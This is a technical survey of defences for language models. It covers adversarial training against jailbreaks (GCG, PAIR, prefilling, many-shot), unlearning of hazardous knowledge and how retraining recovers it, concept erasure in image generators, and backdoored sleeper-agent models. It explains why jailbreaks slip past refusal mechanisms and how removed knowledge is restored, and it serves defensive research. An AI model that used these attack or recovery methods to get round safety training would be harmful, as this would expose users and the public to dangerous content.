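Sheshadri and colleagues ran the defence loss with and without attacks, which compares the left and right cells of the grid's bottom row. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B in percent. AutoPrompt is an older gradient-guided prompt search. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance and adds a GCG string.

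| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 19.7 | 16.5 | 63.8 |
| Both terms, plain requests | 14.3 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 63.9 |
| Both terms, attacks on embeddings and hidden states | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 61.3 |

The average success rate of the five attacks fell from 21.8% to 7.2% after training with the loss alone, and to 2.2% when attacks were added to the training. So the loss helped without attacks in this experiment, except against PAIR. Adding the attacks lowered the MMLU score by about 2.5 points.

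The attacks made a much bigger difference for backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues took five language models with planted backdoors and trained them with DPO on ordinary prompts, without knowing the triggers. A separate model scored the answers to triggered prompts, giving safer answers higher scores. For one backdoor, the score was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after DPO and 2.7 after DPO with latent attacks. For another, DPO made the backdoor stronger. DPO already contains an away term, but the backdoor is inactive on ordinary prompts, so that term has little harmful behaviour to act on. Perturbing the hidden states may bring them close to the state that the trigger produces.

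They also tested the away term without refusals, to remove hazardous biology knowledge. They combined the unlikelihood loss with ordinary training on harmless text. (They call the method gradient ascent, but the formula is −log(1 − p).) Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge fell from 62.5% to 37.4% when they trained without attacks and to 26.9% when they trained with them, where guessing gives 25%. The model trained with attacks also scored slightly higher on a general exam, 32.1% against 30.2%, though both were well below the original model's 39.5%.

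### Dropping one of the terms

The most direct comparison of adversarial training and adversarial unlearning would keep the attacks the same and remove either the toward term or the away term. The papers on R2D2, CAT and latent adversarial training don't appear to report such a run, or any language-model counterpart to Wei and colleagues' two-by-two experiment on image classifiers.

Sheshadri and colleagues varied the attacker's loss so that, in one version, the perturbation only had to make a refusal less likely, not make the harmful answer more likely. Training against these attacks gave comparable or slightly worse protection in most cases, and much worse against GCG and prefilling. This is a reason to generate attacks that elicit the harmful answer, but it doesn't show whether the defender should then make the model unlearn that answer or teach it to refuse instead.

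*Bleeding Pathways* (2025) comes closer with a defence that moves a model's hidden states in a "safe direction". Its ablation defines that direction as away from the hidden states of harmful answers, toward those of refusals, or toward those of a broader range of safe answers that fit the context. Using the broader range as the target gave more robustness than using refusals alone. This suggests that the choice of target matters as well as having one, at least for training on hidden states.

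Later work has mostly kept both terms and changed other parts of the training. *MixAT* (2025) trains on a mixture of embedding attacks and real text attacks, on the grounds that models trained on one kind generalise poorly. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the embedding attacks unchanged and gives the hardest examples more weight. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a general form of adversarial training for language models with the same three parts as R2D2's loss.

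*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) uses the two terms for different purposes. The toward term teaches the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer, as happens in a prefilling attack. The away term applies NPO to harmful answers from a copy of the model that the defender has fine-tuned to comply. The paper includes the away term on the grounds that refusal training doesn't directly remove the harmful knowledge, so a sophisticated prompt could still bring it out.

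*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) omits the away term. It generates several latent perturbations for each harmful request to elicit different kinds of harmful behaviour, and trains the model to refuse under all of them. A second term keeps the model's output on harmless prompts close to the original. If the away term is unnecessary, a method like this should perform equally well with and without it, which would be easy to test.

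### JPU: generating attacks to find what to unlearn

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, start from the idea that unlearning harmful answers to plain requests misses some of the weights that jailbreaks rely on. They examined a model defended with Eraser, which is based on gradient ascent. In the middle layers, the weights that mattered most when a jailbreak succeeded had little overlap with those that mattered for plain harmful requests. Their method, Jailbreak Path Unlearning (JPU), therefore generates attacks throughout training and uses them to choose which weights to change.

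It begins with a buffer of 200 jailbreak templates and strategies, covering five methods, which it applies to a set of 50 harmful requests. Each round has three stages:

1. **Find attacks that work.** JPU draws prompts from the buffer and computes the model's loss on a standard refusal. If the loss is above 0.5, the model isn't reliably refusing, so JPU keeps the prompt and creates variants of it. It discards the rest.
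2. **Find the weights involved.** For these prompts, JPU estimates how much each connection from the middle layers onward contributes to the score of "Sure", a typical first word of a compliant answer. It subtracts the contribution the connection makes on ordinary prompts and selects the top 5%.
3. **Retrain those weights.** The loss raises the probability of a refusal and pulls the model's hidden state toward the average state for safe examples. A third term preserves ordinary answers.

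JPU comes closest to generating jailbreaks and then unlearning what they elicit, but its loss contains no term that lowers the probability of a harmful answer. It uses "Sure" to help select the weights, then trains them only toward a refusal or a safe state. By the definitions used here, JPU is therefore adversarial training restricted to a small part of the network. Wang and colleagues chose this approach, arguing that simply deleting the selected weights would suppress some activity without teaching the model a safe response.

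The table shows attack success rates, in percent, against JPU and several other defences from across the grid. RSFT repeatedly fine-tunes the model against newly generated attack prompts. Eraser uses gradient ascent on harmful answers, and CKU unlearns harmful knowledge while protecting the neurons most important for safety. The decoding attack changes how the model samples its words instead of changing the prompt. The mixed set contains 70,000 prompts from six jailbreak methods.

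| Defence | Llama 2, GCG | Llama 2, decoding | Llama 2, mixed | Llama 3, GCG | Llama 3, decoding | Llama 3, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.54 | 19.00 | 21.15 | 9.04 | 17.00 | 16.43 |
| RSFT | 2.31 | 9.00 | 15.20 | 1.92 | 7.00 | 15.10 |
| Eraser | 4.62 | 7.00 | 14.76 | 3.46 | 8.00 | 15.90 |
| Safe Unlearning | 4.42 | 8.00 | 13.45 | 3.27 | 7.00 | 15.65 |
| Circuit breakers | 4.81 | 10.00 | 11.15 | 3.65 | 8.00 | 14.80 |
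| CKU | 4.23 | 7.00 | 8.15 | 2.69 | 6.00 | 14.10 |
| JPU | 0.58 | 1.00 | 4.44 | 0.96 | 4.00 | 12.20 |

JPU has the lowest rate in every column. But on Llama 3 it only reduced the success rate of the mixed attacks from 16.43% to 12.20%, a drop of about a quarter. The mixed set also favours JPU, because it uses the same 50 harmful requests as JPU's training buffer. The decoding results are better evidence, because they use different requests and a kind of attack that JPU wasn't trained on.

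The comparison between RSFT and Safe Unlearning is more directly relevant to the choice between adversarial training and unlearning. RSFT did better against GCG on both models. Against the other two attacks, Safe Unlearning did better on Llama 2, and the two methods were within a point of each other on Llama 3. Neither approach was clearly better here, and the methods differ in their data as well as their losses.

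Two ablations help explain JPU's results. When Wang and colleagues replaced the changing buffer with a fixed one, attacks succeeded more often, even when the fixed buffer contained every attack type. When they retrained randomly chosen weights instead of the selected ones, attacks succeeded almost as often as they did against the undefended model. JPU also reduced refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous, from 28.8% to 22.4% on Llama 2 and from 3.2% to 1.6% on Llama 3.

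### Protecting an erased concept in an image generator

*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds adversarial training to a method for making an image generator unlearn a concept, so that the same training erases the concept and makes it harder for attackers to recover. This is the reverse of the work on jailbreaks, where developers added unlearning to adversarial training.

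A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing a little at a time. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and a larger network, the UNet, uses them to predict the noise at each step. ESD, the erasure method that Zhang and colleagues build on, trains the model to move away from the concept. Let e(c) be the original model's noise prediction for a prompt naming the concept, and e(∅) its prediction for an empty prompt. The new target for that prompt is:

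e(∅) − η · [e(c) − e(∅)]

If one number in the prediction is 1.0 for the empty prompt and 1.4 for the concept, then with η = 1 the target is 0.6, which is as far below 1.0 as 1.4 is above it. ESD's loss is the squared distance from this target. This loss has a minimum, so it avoids the runaway training that can affect gradient ascent.

When the concept was nudity, ESD stopped the Stable Diffusion v1.4 model from producing it on ordinary prompts, but an attack that altered the prompts still succeeded 73.24% of the time. The method of Zhang and colleagues, AdvUnlearn, starts from the original model and erases the concept by alternating between two steps:

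- **Inner step.** Search for a short prefix that makes the current model's noise prediction match the original model's prediction for the concept. The search takes 30 gradient steps on the prefix's embedding.
- **Outer step.** Apply the erasure loss to the prompt with that prefix, so that the altered prompt no longer produces the concept either.

This is adversarial unlearning in the full sense, because it generates attacks and trains the model not to produce the content they recover. But a direct implementation also made the model's ordinary pictures worse. The table shows this using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much a set of generated pictures differs statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

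| Method | Part trained | Attack success rate (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 100 | 16.70 |
| ESD | UNet | 73.24 | 18.18 |
| ESD with attacks | UNet | 43.48 | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn, with retain term | UNet | 64.79 | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52 | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn, with retain term | Text encoder | 21.13 | 19.34 |

The first remedy was a retain term, which penalises changes in the noise predictions for 243 harmless prompts of the form "a photo of" some object, after a language model has filtered out any related to the erased concept. This restored most of the picture quality but lost most of the robustness. Training the text encoder instead of the UNet gave a much better compromise. The main results don't include a text encoder trained with the retain term but without attacks, so it is unclear how much of that improvement comes from adversarial training.

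The 30-step search takes 79 seconds per training step. A one-step version takes 12 seconds and leaves an attack success rate of 28.87%. AdvUnlearn also works on narrower concepts. After it erased Van Gogh's painting style, the prompt attack succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 36% after ESD.

A stronger attack learns a new embedding for the erased concept from example pictures and inserts it into the prompt. It succeeded 39.44% of the time for nudity and 28% for Van Gogh's style. AdvUnlearn changes only the text encoder, so the UNet that draws the pictures is unchanged and can probably still draw the concept given suitable input.

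## What stays in a language model after each kind of training

A developer who says that a language model has "forgotten" how to make a bomb may mean that the model doesn't produce the instructions, that the instructions have become improbable, or that the information is no longer in the weights. Each claim needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
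| The model doesn't produce the answer | A low ASR over many kinds of prompt | Prompts that nobody tried |
| The answer has become improbable | High perplexity on harmful answers | The same content in other words, or after another prompt |
| The information is no longer in the weights | Training on other data doesn't bring it back, and the model relearns no faster than one that never had it | Information hidden where this training doesn't reach |

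Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the third claim an exact form. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the information completely if

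I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning would be the same apart from chance variation.

Lowering an answer's probability doesn't meet this standard. Suppose the correct year is 1948, and unlearning lowers its probability from 0.95 to 0.01, so that "1949" rises to 0.99. The model now gives the wrong year, but anyone who knows the method can work out the right one, because the same training would have produced the opposite probabilities if the correct year were 1949. Equal probabilities would at least be consistent with removal. Entropy maximisation stops at that point, while unlikelihood loss and gradient ascent keep lowering the correct answer's probability if training continues.

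*Position* (2026) uses "machine unlearning" only in its original sense of making a model match one retrained without the data in question. Under this definition, the unlearned model would also lose any useful ability that depended on those data. A method designed to keep that ability may be valuable, but the paper classes it as suppression, editing or alignment.

### Two models with the same perplexity

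High perplexity doesn't show that a model has lost its knowledge of a subject. A model that assigns equal probability to 32,000 tokens has a perplexity of 32,000. A model that was never trained on the subject has a far lower perplexity on a text about it, because it can still predict grammar and common words. Safe Unlearning raised the perplexity of harmful answers to several hundred thousand, which is worse than random guessing. The models had evidently learned to avoid such texts, or to assign very high probability to other tokens.

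Now suppose that two models, A and B, both give a harmful text a perplexity of 500,000, and a developer trains them further on harmless material that contains none of its content. A third model, which never saw the subject, serves as a control. The figures are invented:

| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 500,000 | 3 |
| B | 500,000 | 12 |
| Control | 12 | 12 |

Before the extra training, the first two claims were true of both A and B. The third was false of A, because the harmless material couldn't have taught it the content. B now predicts the text no better than the control, as we would expect if the information were gone.

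If B had stayed at 500,000, the test would have been less informative, because the suppression would have survived the extra training and the suppressed information might still be in the model.

Even a fall to 12 doesn't prove that the content is gone, because training on other material might have restored more of it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes cases in which training on loosely related or seemingly unrelated text brought back passages that a model was supposed to have forgotten. The paper identifies syntax, or sentence structure, as a hidden cause of these failures. A developer who chose harmless material by subject alone could therefore miss text that restores the content.

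Real models can differ in the way A and B do. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared versions of a model that, before retraining, had nearly identical accuracy on the facts they were meant to forget and performed similarly on ordinary text. After retraining, the version whose unlearning included the paper's new component recovered less accuracy on those facts in both datasets.

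### How the weight update treats unsafe inputs

Information can survive safety training because the training may add a small new mechanism and leave the old one in place. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) looked for such a mechanism in small language models with about three million weights, trained on an invented language.

Each input in this language consists of two operations and a string of 15 to 25 tokens, and the correct output is the result of applying both operations to the string. An operation corresponds to a verb such as "design", and the string to its object. Neither is unsafe alone, but a combination can be. For example, "design a bicycle" and "the history of bombs" are harmless, while "design a bomb" is not. Safety training taught the models to answer unsafe combinations with a single "null" token, the equivalent of a refusal.

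Jain and colleagues compared three methods of safety training. The first, supervised safety training, uses cross-entropy on the preferred output, like refusal fine-tuning. The second is DPO. The third, their version of unlearning, combines cross-entropy on the preferred output with gradient ascent on the unwanted one, which trains the model toward the first and away from the second. None of the three methods trains on generated attacks.

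To see what changed, they subtracted the weights of a layer before safety training, W, from those after it. Call the difference ΔW. For an input that reaches the layer as a list of numbers a, the layer now computes:

(W + ΔW) a = W a + ΔW a

The first term is the original computation, and the second is the effect of safety training. The second term was large for unsafe inputs and close to zero for safe ones. It mostly pointed in directions that W itself could hardly produce, so it moved unsafe inputs into a separate cluster.

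As a simplified example, suppose ΔW measures one feature of the input, multiplies it by 3 and adds the result to a "refuse" signal, and the model refuses whenever the signal exceeds 1. A safe input with 0.02 of the feature adds 0.06 and a plainly unsafe one with 0.8 adds 2.4, so the model easily separates them. A jailbreak with only 0.05 adds 0.15, so the model treats it as safe, and W a still leads to the unsafe answer.

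This is roughly what Jain and colleagues found with all three methods. They tested three kinds of jailbreak: one combined a safe operation with an unsafe one, another mixed safe and unsafe text, and the third used an operation that was missing from the safety data but did the same thing as one that was there. The third is like asking in a language that the safety training didn't cover. The table shows how accurately the models carried out the instructions, in percent, for the higher of two learning rates:

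| Training | Plain unsafe input | Mixed operations | Mixed text | Unfamiliar operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 51.6 | 88.1 | 100 | 100 |
| DPO | 11.8 | 31.5 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| Unlearning | 5.0 | 27.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 |

DPO and unlearning resisted the mixed operations much better than supervised training did, and separated safe and unsafe inputs more clearly inside the network. But the two stronger jailbreaks, on which ΔW had little effect, defeated every method almost completely.

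All three models also gave the null token for at least 99.6% of plain unsafe inputs. For supervised training, that rate and the accuracy in the first column add up to over 150%, so they can't describe the same answers. The accuracies in the table presumably come from letting the model continue a correct answer that has already begun, as in a prefilling attack. If so, the supervised model almost always refused but could still carry out about half of the unsafe task once the answer had been started for it. The first claim would then be true of this model, but the second would not.

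Jain and colleagues analysed only jailbreaks that had succeeded. These would rarely trigger the refusal mechanism, so this selection explains some of their resemblance to safe inputs. The resemblance also grew with the strength of the attack, which is better evidence than the resemblance alone. Safe and unsafe instructions also formed separate clusters in Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, which suggests that the mechanism isn't peculiar to the invented language.

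Unlearning failed here, which seems to conflict with Safe Unlearning's success against many jailbreaks. The difference may be that Safe Unlearning relies on similarities between real harmful answers. In the invented language, each answer depends on the particular string and operations, so two unsafe answers may have nothing in common.

### Testing whether information is hidden or gone

A relearning test that retrains a model on the facts it was meant to forget can teach it those facts again. Deeb and Roger avoid this by choosing facts that are independent of one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They make the model unlearn all of them, retrain it on some and test it on the rest. Learning some of the years doesn't help the model work out the others, so any improvement on the facts left out of retraining must come from information that was still in the weights.

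They report a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Both accuracies are measured on the facts left out of the retraining. Deeb and Roger tested gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly using Llama 3 8B. Every method that kept general performance nearly intact had a recovery rate of at least 88% for knowledge from the model's original training. Even when they allowed unlearning to damage general performance much more, retraining often restored the facts.

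Because the tests were multiple-choice, the recovery rate stays above zero even when the information is gone. If the original model scores 80% on questions with four options, random guessing would score 25%, which is a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, which indicates that most of the knowledge remained.

The results differed for random birthdays of invented people, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers, but still high for RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so the first two methods may have removed nearly all knowledge of them. This is only one dataset, but it suggests that unlearning looks more thorough in studies that teach a model new facts and then remove them than it is for older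 knowledge.

Deeb and Roger checked that the test can detect hidden facts by building a model that was certain to contain some. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until its accuracy reached 98%. Then they unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the first half still held the information. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on others brought it back to 83%. A high recovery rate is strong evidence that information remains. The test could still miss facts if a method hid each one in a different part of the network, so a low rate is weaker evidence that the information is gone.

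Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with DPO as an example of ordinary safety training. They applied all three to Zephyr-7B, a small chat model, and measured its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. They took the option to which the model gave the highest probability, so a refusal couldn't conceal the answer. The last column below is the highest score in their main comparison of recovery methods, which needed access to the weights:

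| Model | Accuracy after the defence | Accuracy after recovery | General knowledge (MMLU) before recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4 | – | 58.1 |
| RMU | 29.9 | 64.7 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 47.4 | 52.1 |
| DPO | 27.9 | 57.3 | 49.7 |

RMU, NPO and DPO all brought accuracy close to guessing, but Łucki and colleagues recovered essentially all of the hazardous knowledge from the RMU model. NPO resisted recovery better than DPO in this comparison, though longer training on harmless text restored the original accuracy under all three methods. Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, as safety training does, and question whether it protects any better.

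The researchers also tried to read the answers from the network's intermediate layers. Accuracy at the best layer was 48.2% for DPO, 38.6% for NPO and 31.8% for RMU. By that measure, RMU appeared to remove the most knowledge, although it was the easiest to reverse. Intermediate layers show only what the network computes for a given question, and RMU disrupts that computation but may leave the underlying knowledge in the weights.

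These results matter most for models whose weights are public. A company that keeps the weights private can prevent outsiders from retraining the model. However, Łucki and colleagues also recovered a good deal of the knowledge through prompts alone.

### Distillation after unlearning

If unlearning leaves information in the old weights, one remedy is to copy the model's behaviour into new weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) do this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by distillation, which trains a "student" model to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher".

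Their first experiment shows that matching outputs isn't enough to remove an ability. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, with Korean as the ability to remove. They trained an ideal model, the "oracle", on English alone. Then they trained two students to copy the oracle's outputs on both languages. One started from the bilingual model and the other from random weights.

Both students learned to imitate the oracle almost perfectly. But when Lee and colleagues trained them on Korean, the student that had started from the bilingual model learned it much faster than the other, which was about as slow as the oracle. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where the training was meant to remove multiplication and division, and the models kept addition and subtraction.

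This is close to the case of models A and B, except that the further training used the forgotten subject itself. A student could therefore learn Korean from the new data, and only the comparison with the oracle shows that one student had a head start. Zhu and colleagues define complete backdoor unlearning by comparing outputs, so their definition would treat both students as equally successful.

In practice no oracle is available, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. They made it with gradient ascent plus a retain term, entropy maximisation or RMU, then distilled it into a randomly initialised student. The student relearned the removed ability much more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained without the unwanted data. It inherits no weights trained on Korean that could be reactivated, and the teacher's outputs teach it little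 Korean.

The result of distillation depends on how well the teacher model has unlearned. In arithmetic, entropy maximisation left the model with 80% accuracy on the abilities it was meant to keep and 1.3% on those it was meant to lose. RMU left it with 62% and 6.8%, and distillation helped less.

Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned weights and repairs them by distillation:

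θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

N is random noise, β sets its size, and a higher α keeps less of the old network. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 2.0 and a noise value of 0.5 give a new weight of (0.4 × 2.0) + (0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.83. Raising α slowed relearning but increased the distillation required to restore ordinary performance. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing power used for that retraining.

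The advantage was less clear on a realistic task. When Lee and colleagues removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, UNDO slowed relearning but lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.88% on average. Other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance to relearning and accuracy. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, since it used text equal to 0.015% of the model's original training data.

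Later studies of unlearning alone also find that existing methods are easy to reverse:

- *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) reports that further training reversed NPO within ten steps on text from the Harry Potter books. Its alternative keeps the knowledge in a part of the network that the developer can switch off. With that part off, the model relearned the text like one retrained without it.
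- *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) found that accuracy on hazardous biology questions after NPO rose from 26% to 63% with relearning. With the paper's added protection, it reached only 36%.
- *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) removed deceptive behaviour instead of knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning on a few dozen examples could reverse the removal, which the paper takes as a sign that current methods are shallow.

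### What adversarial training leaves behind

Adversarial training has a related weakness in that it acts only on the attacks the defender's search finds. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a backdoor that made it behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Hubinger's team found that adversarial training could even strengthen the backdoor.

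A backdoor can become stronger if the trigger works more often, or if the model distinguishes the real trigger from similar prompts more precisely. Suppose the trigger is a specific year, and a search finds 100 prompts that set off the harmful behaviour without it, perhaps because they mention calendars or the near future. Training the model to behave well on all 100 could weaken the harmful behaviour in general, or it could teach the model to respond only to the exact year. The attack success rate on generated attacks would fall to zero in both cases, but in the second the backdoor would still work and be harder for testers to discover. The finding shows that this kind of failure is possible, not that adversarial training usually strengthens backdoors.

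Sheshadri and colleagues present their attacks on hidden states as a solution to this problem. Their good results on triggered prompts support the claim that the model doesn't produce the behaviour, but don't show whether the behaviour would return after further training.

Researchers added latent attacks to several unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and RMU, and tested how easily the models relearned the removed knowledge. They report that these models needed substantially more examples to relearn it than models trained with the same unlearning methods alone. They didn't compare unlearning against adversarial training that only teaches refusals.

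In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison using circuit breakers and found less benefit from latent adversarial training. Circuit breakers performed about equally well overall with and without it, although the combination tended to resist some prompt attacks better. The two studies used different models and unlearning methods, so the value of adversarial training against relearning probably depends on what the defender combines it with.

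O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models resist relearning dangerous material better if they never learn it in the first place. They removed documents that might contain hazardous biology from the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They selected the documents using a list of suspicious terms, and in some versions a classifier then checked part of the selection. The stronger filter removed about 8% to 9% of documents, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much as the defences applied after training.

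*DETER* (2026) reports that models learn an unwanted subject more slowly if their original training actively suppressed learning about it than if the subject was only filtered out of their training data. Slow relearning may therefore reflect an obstacle to learning as well as missing information.

A model that lacks dangerous information can still produce a harmful answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use such information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance in web search results. Circuit breakers gave some protection in that situation, but none of the defences withstood attacks that combined further training with information supplied in the prompt.
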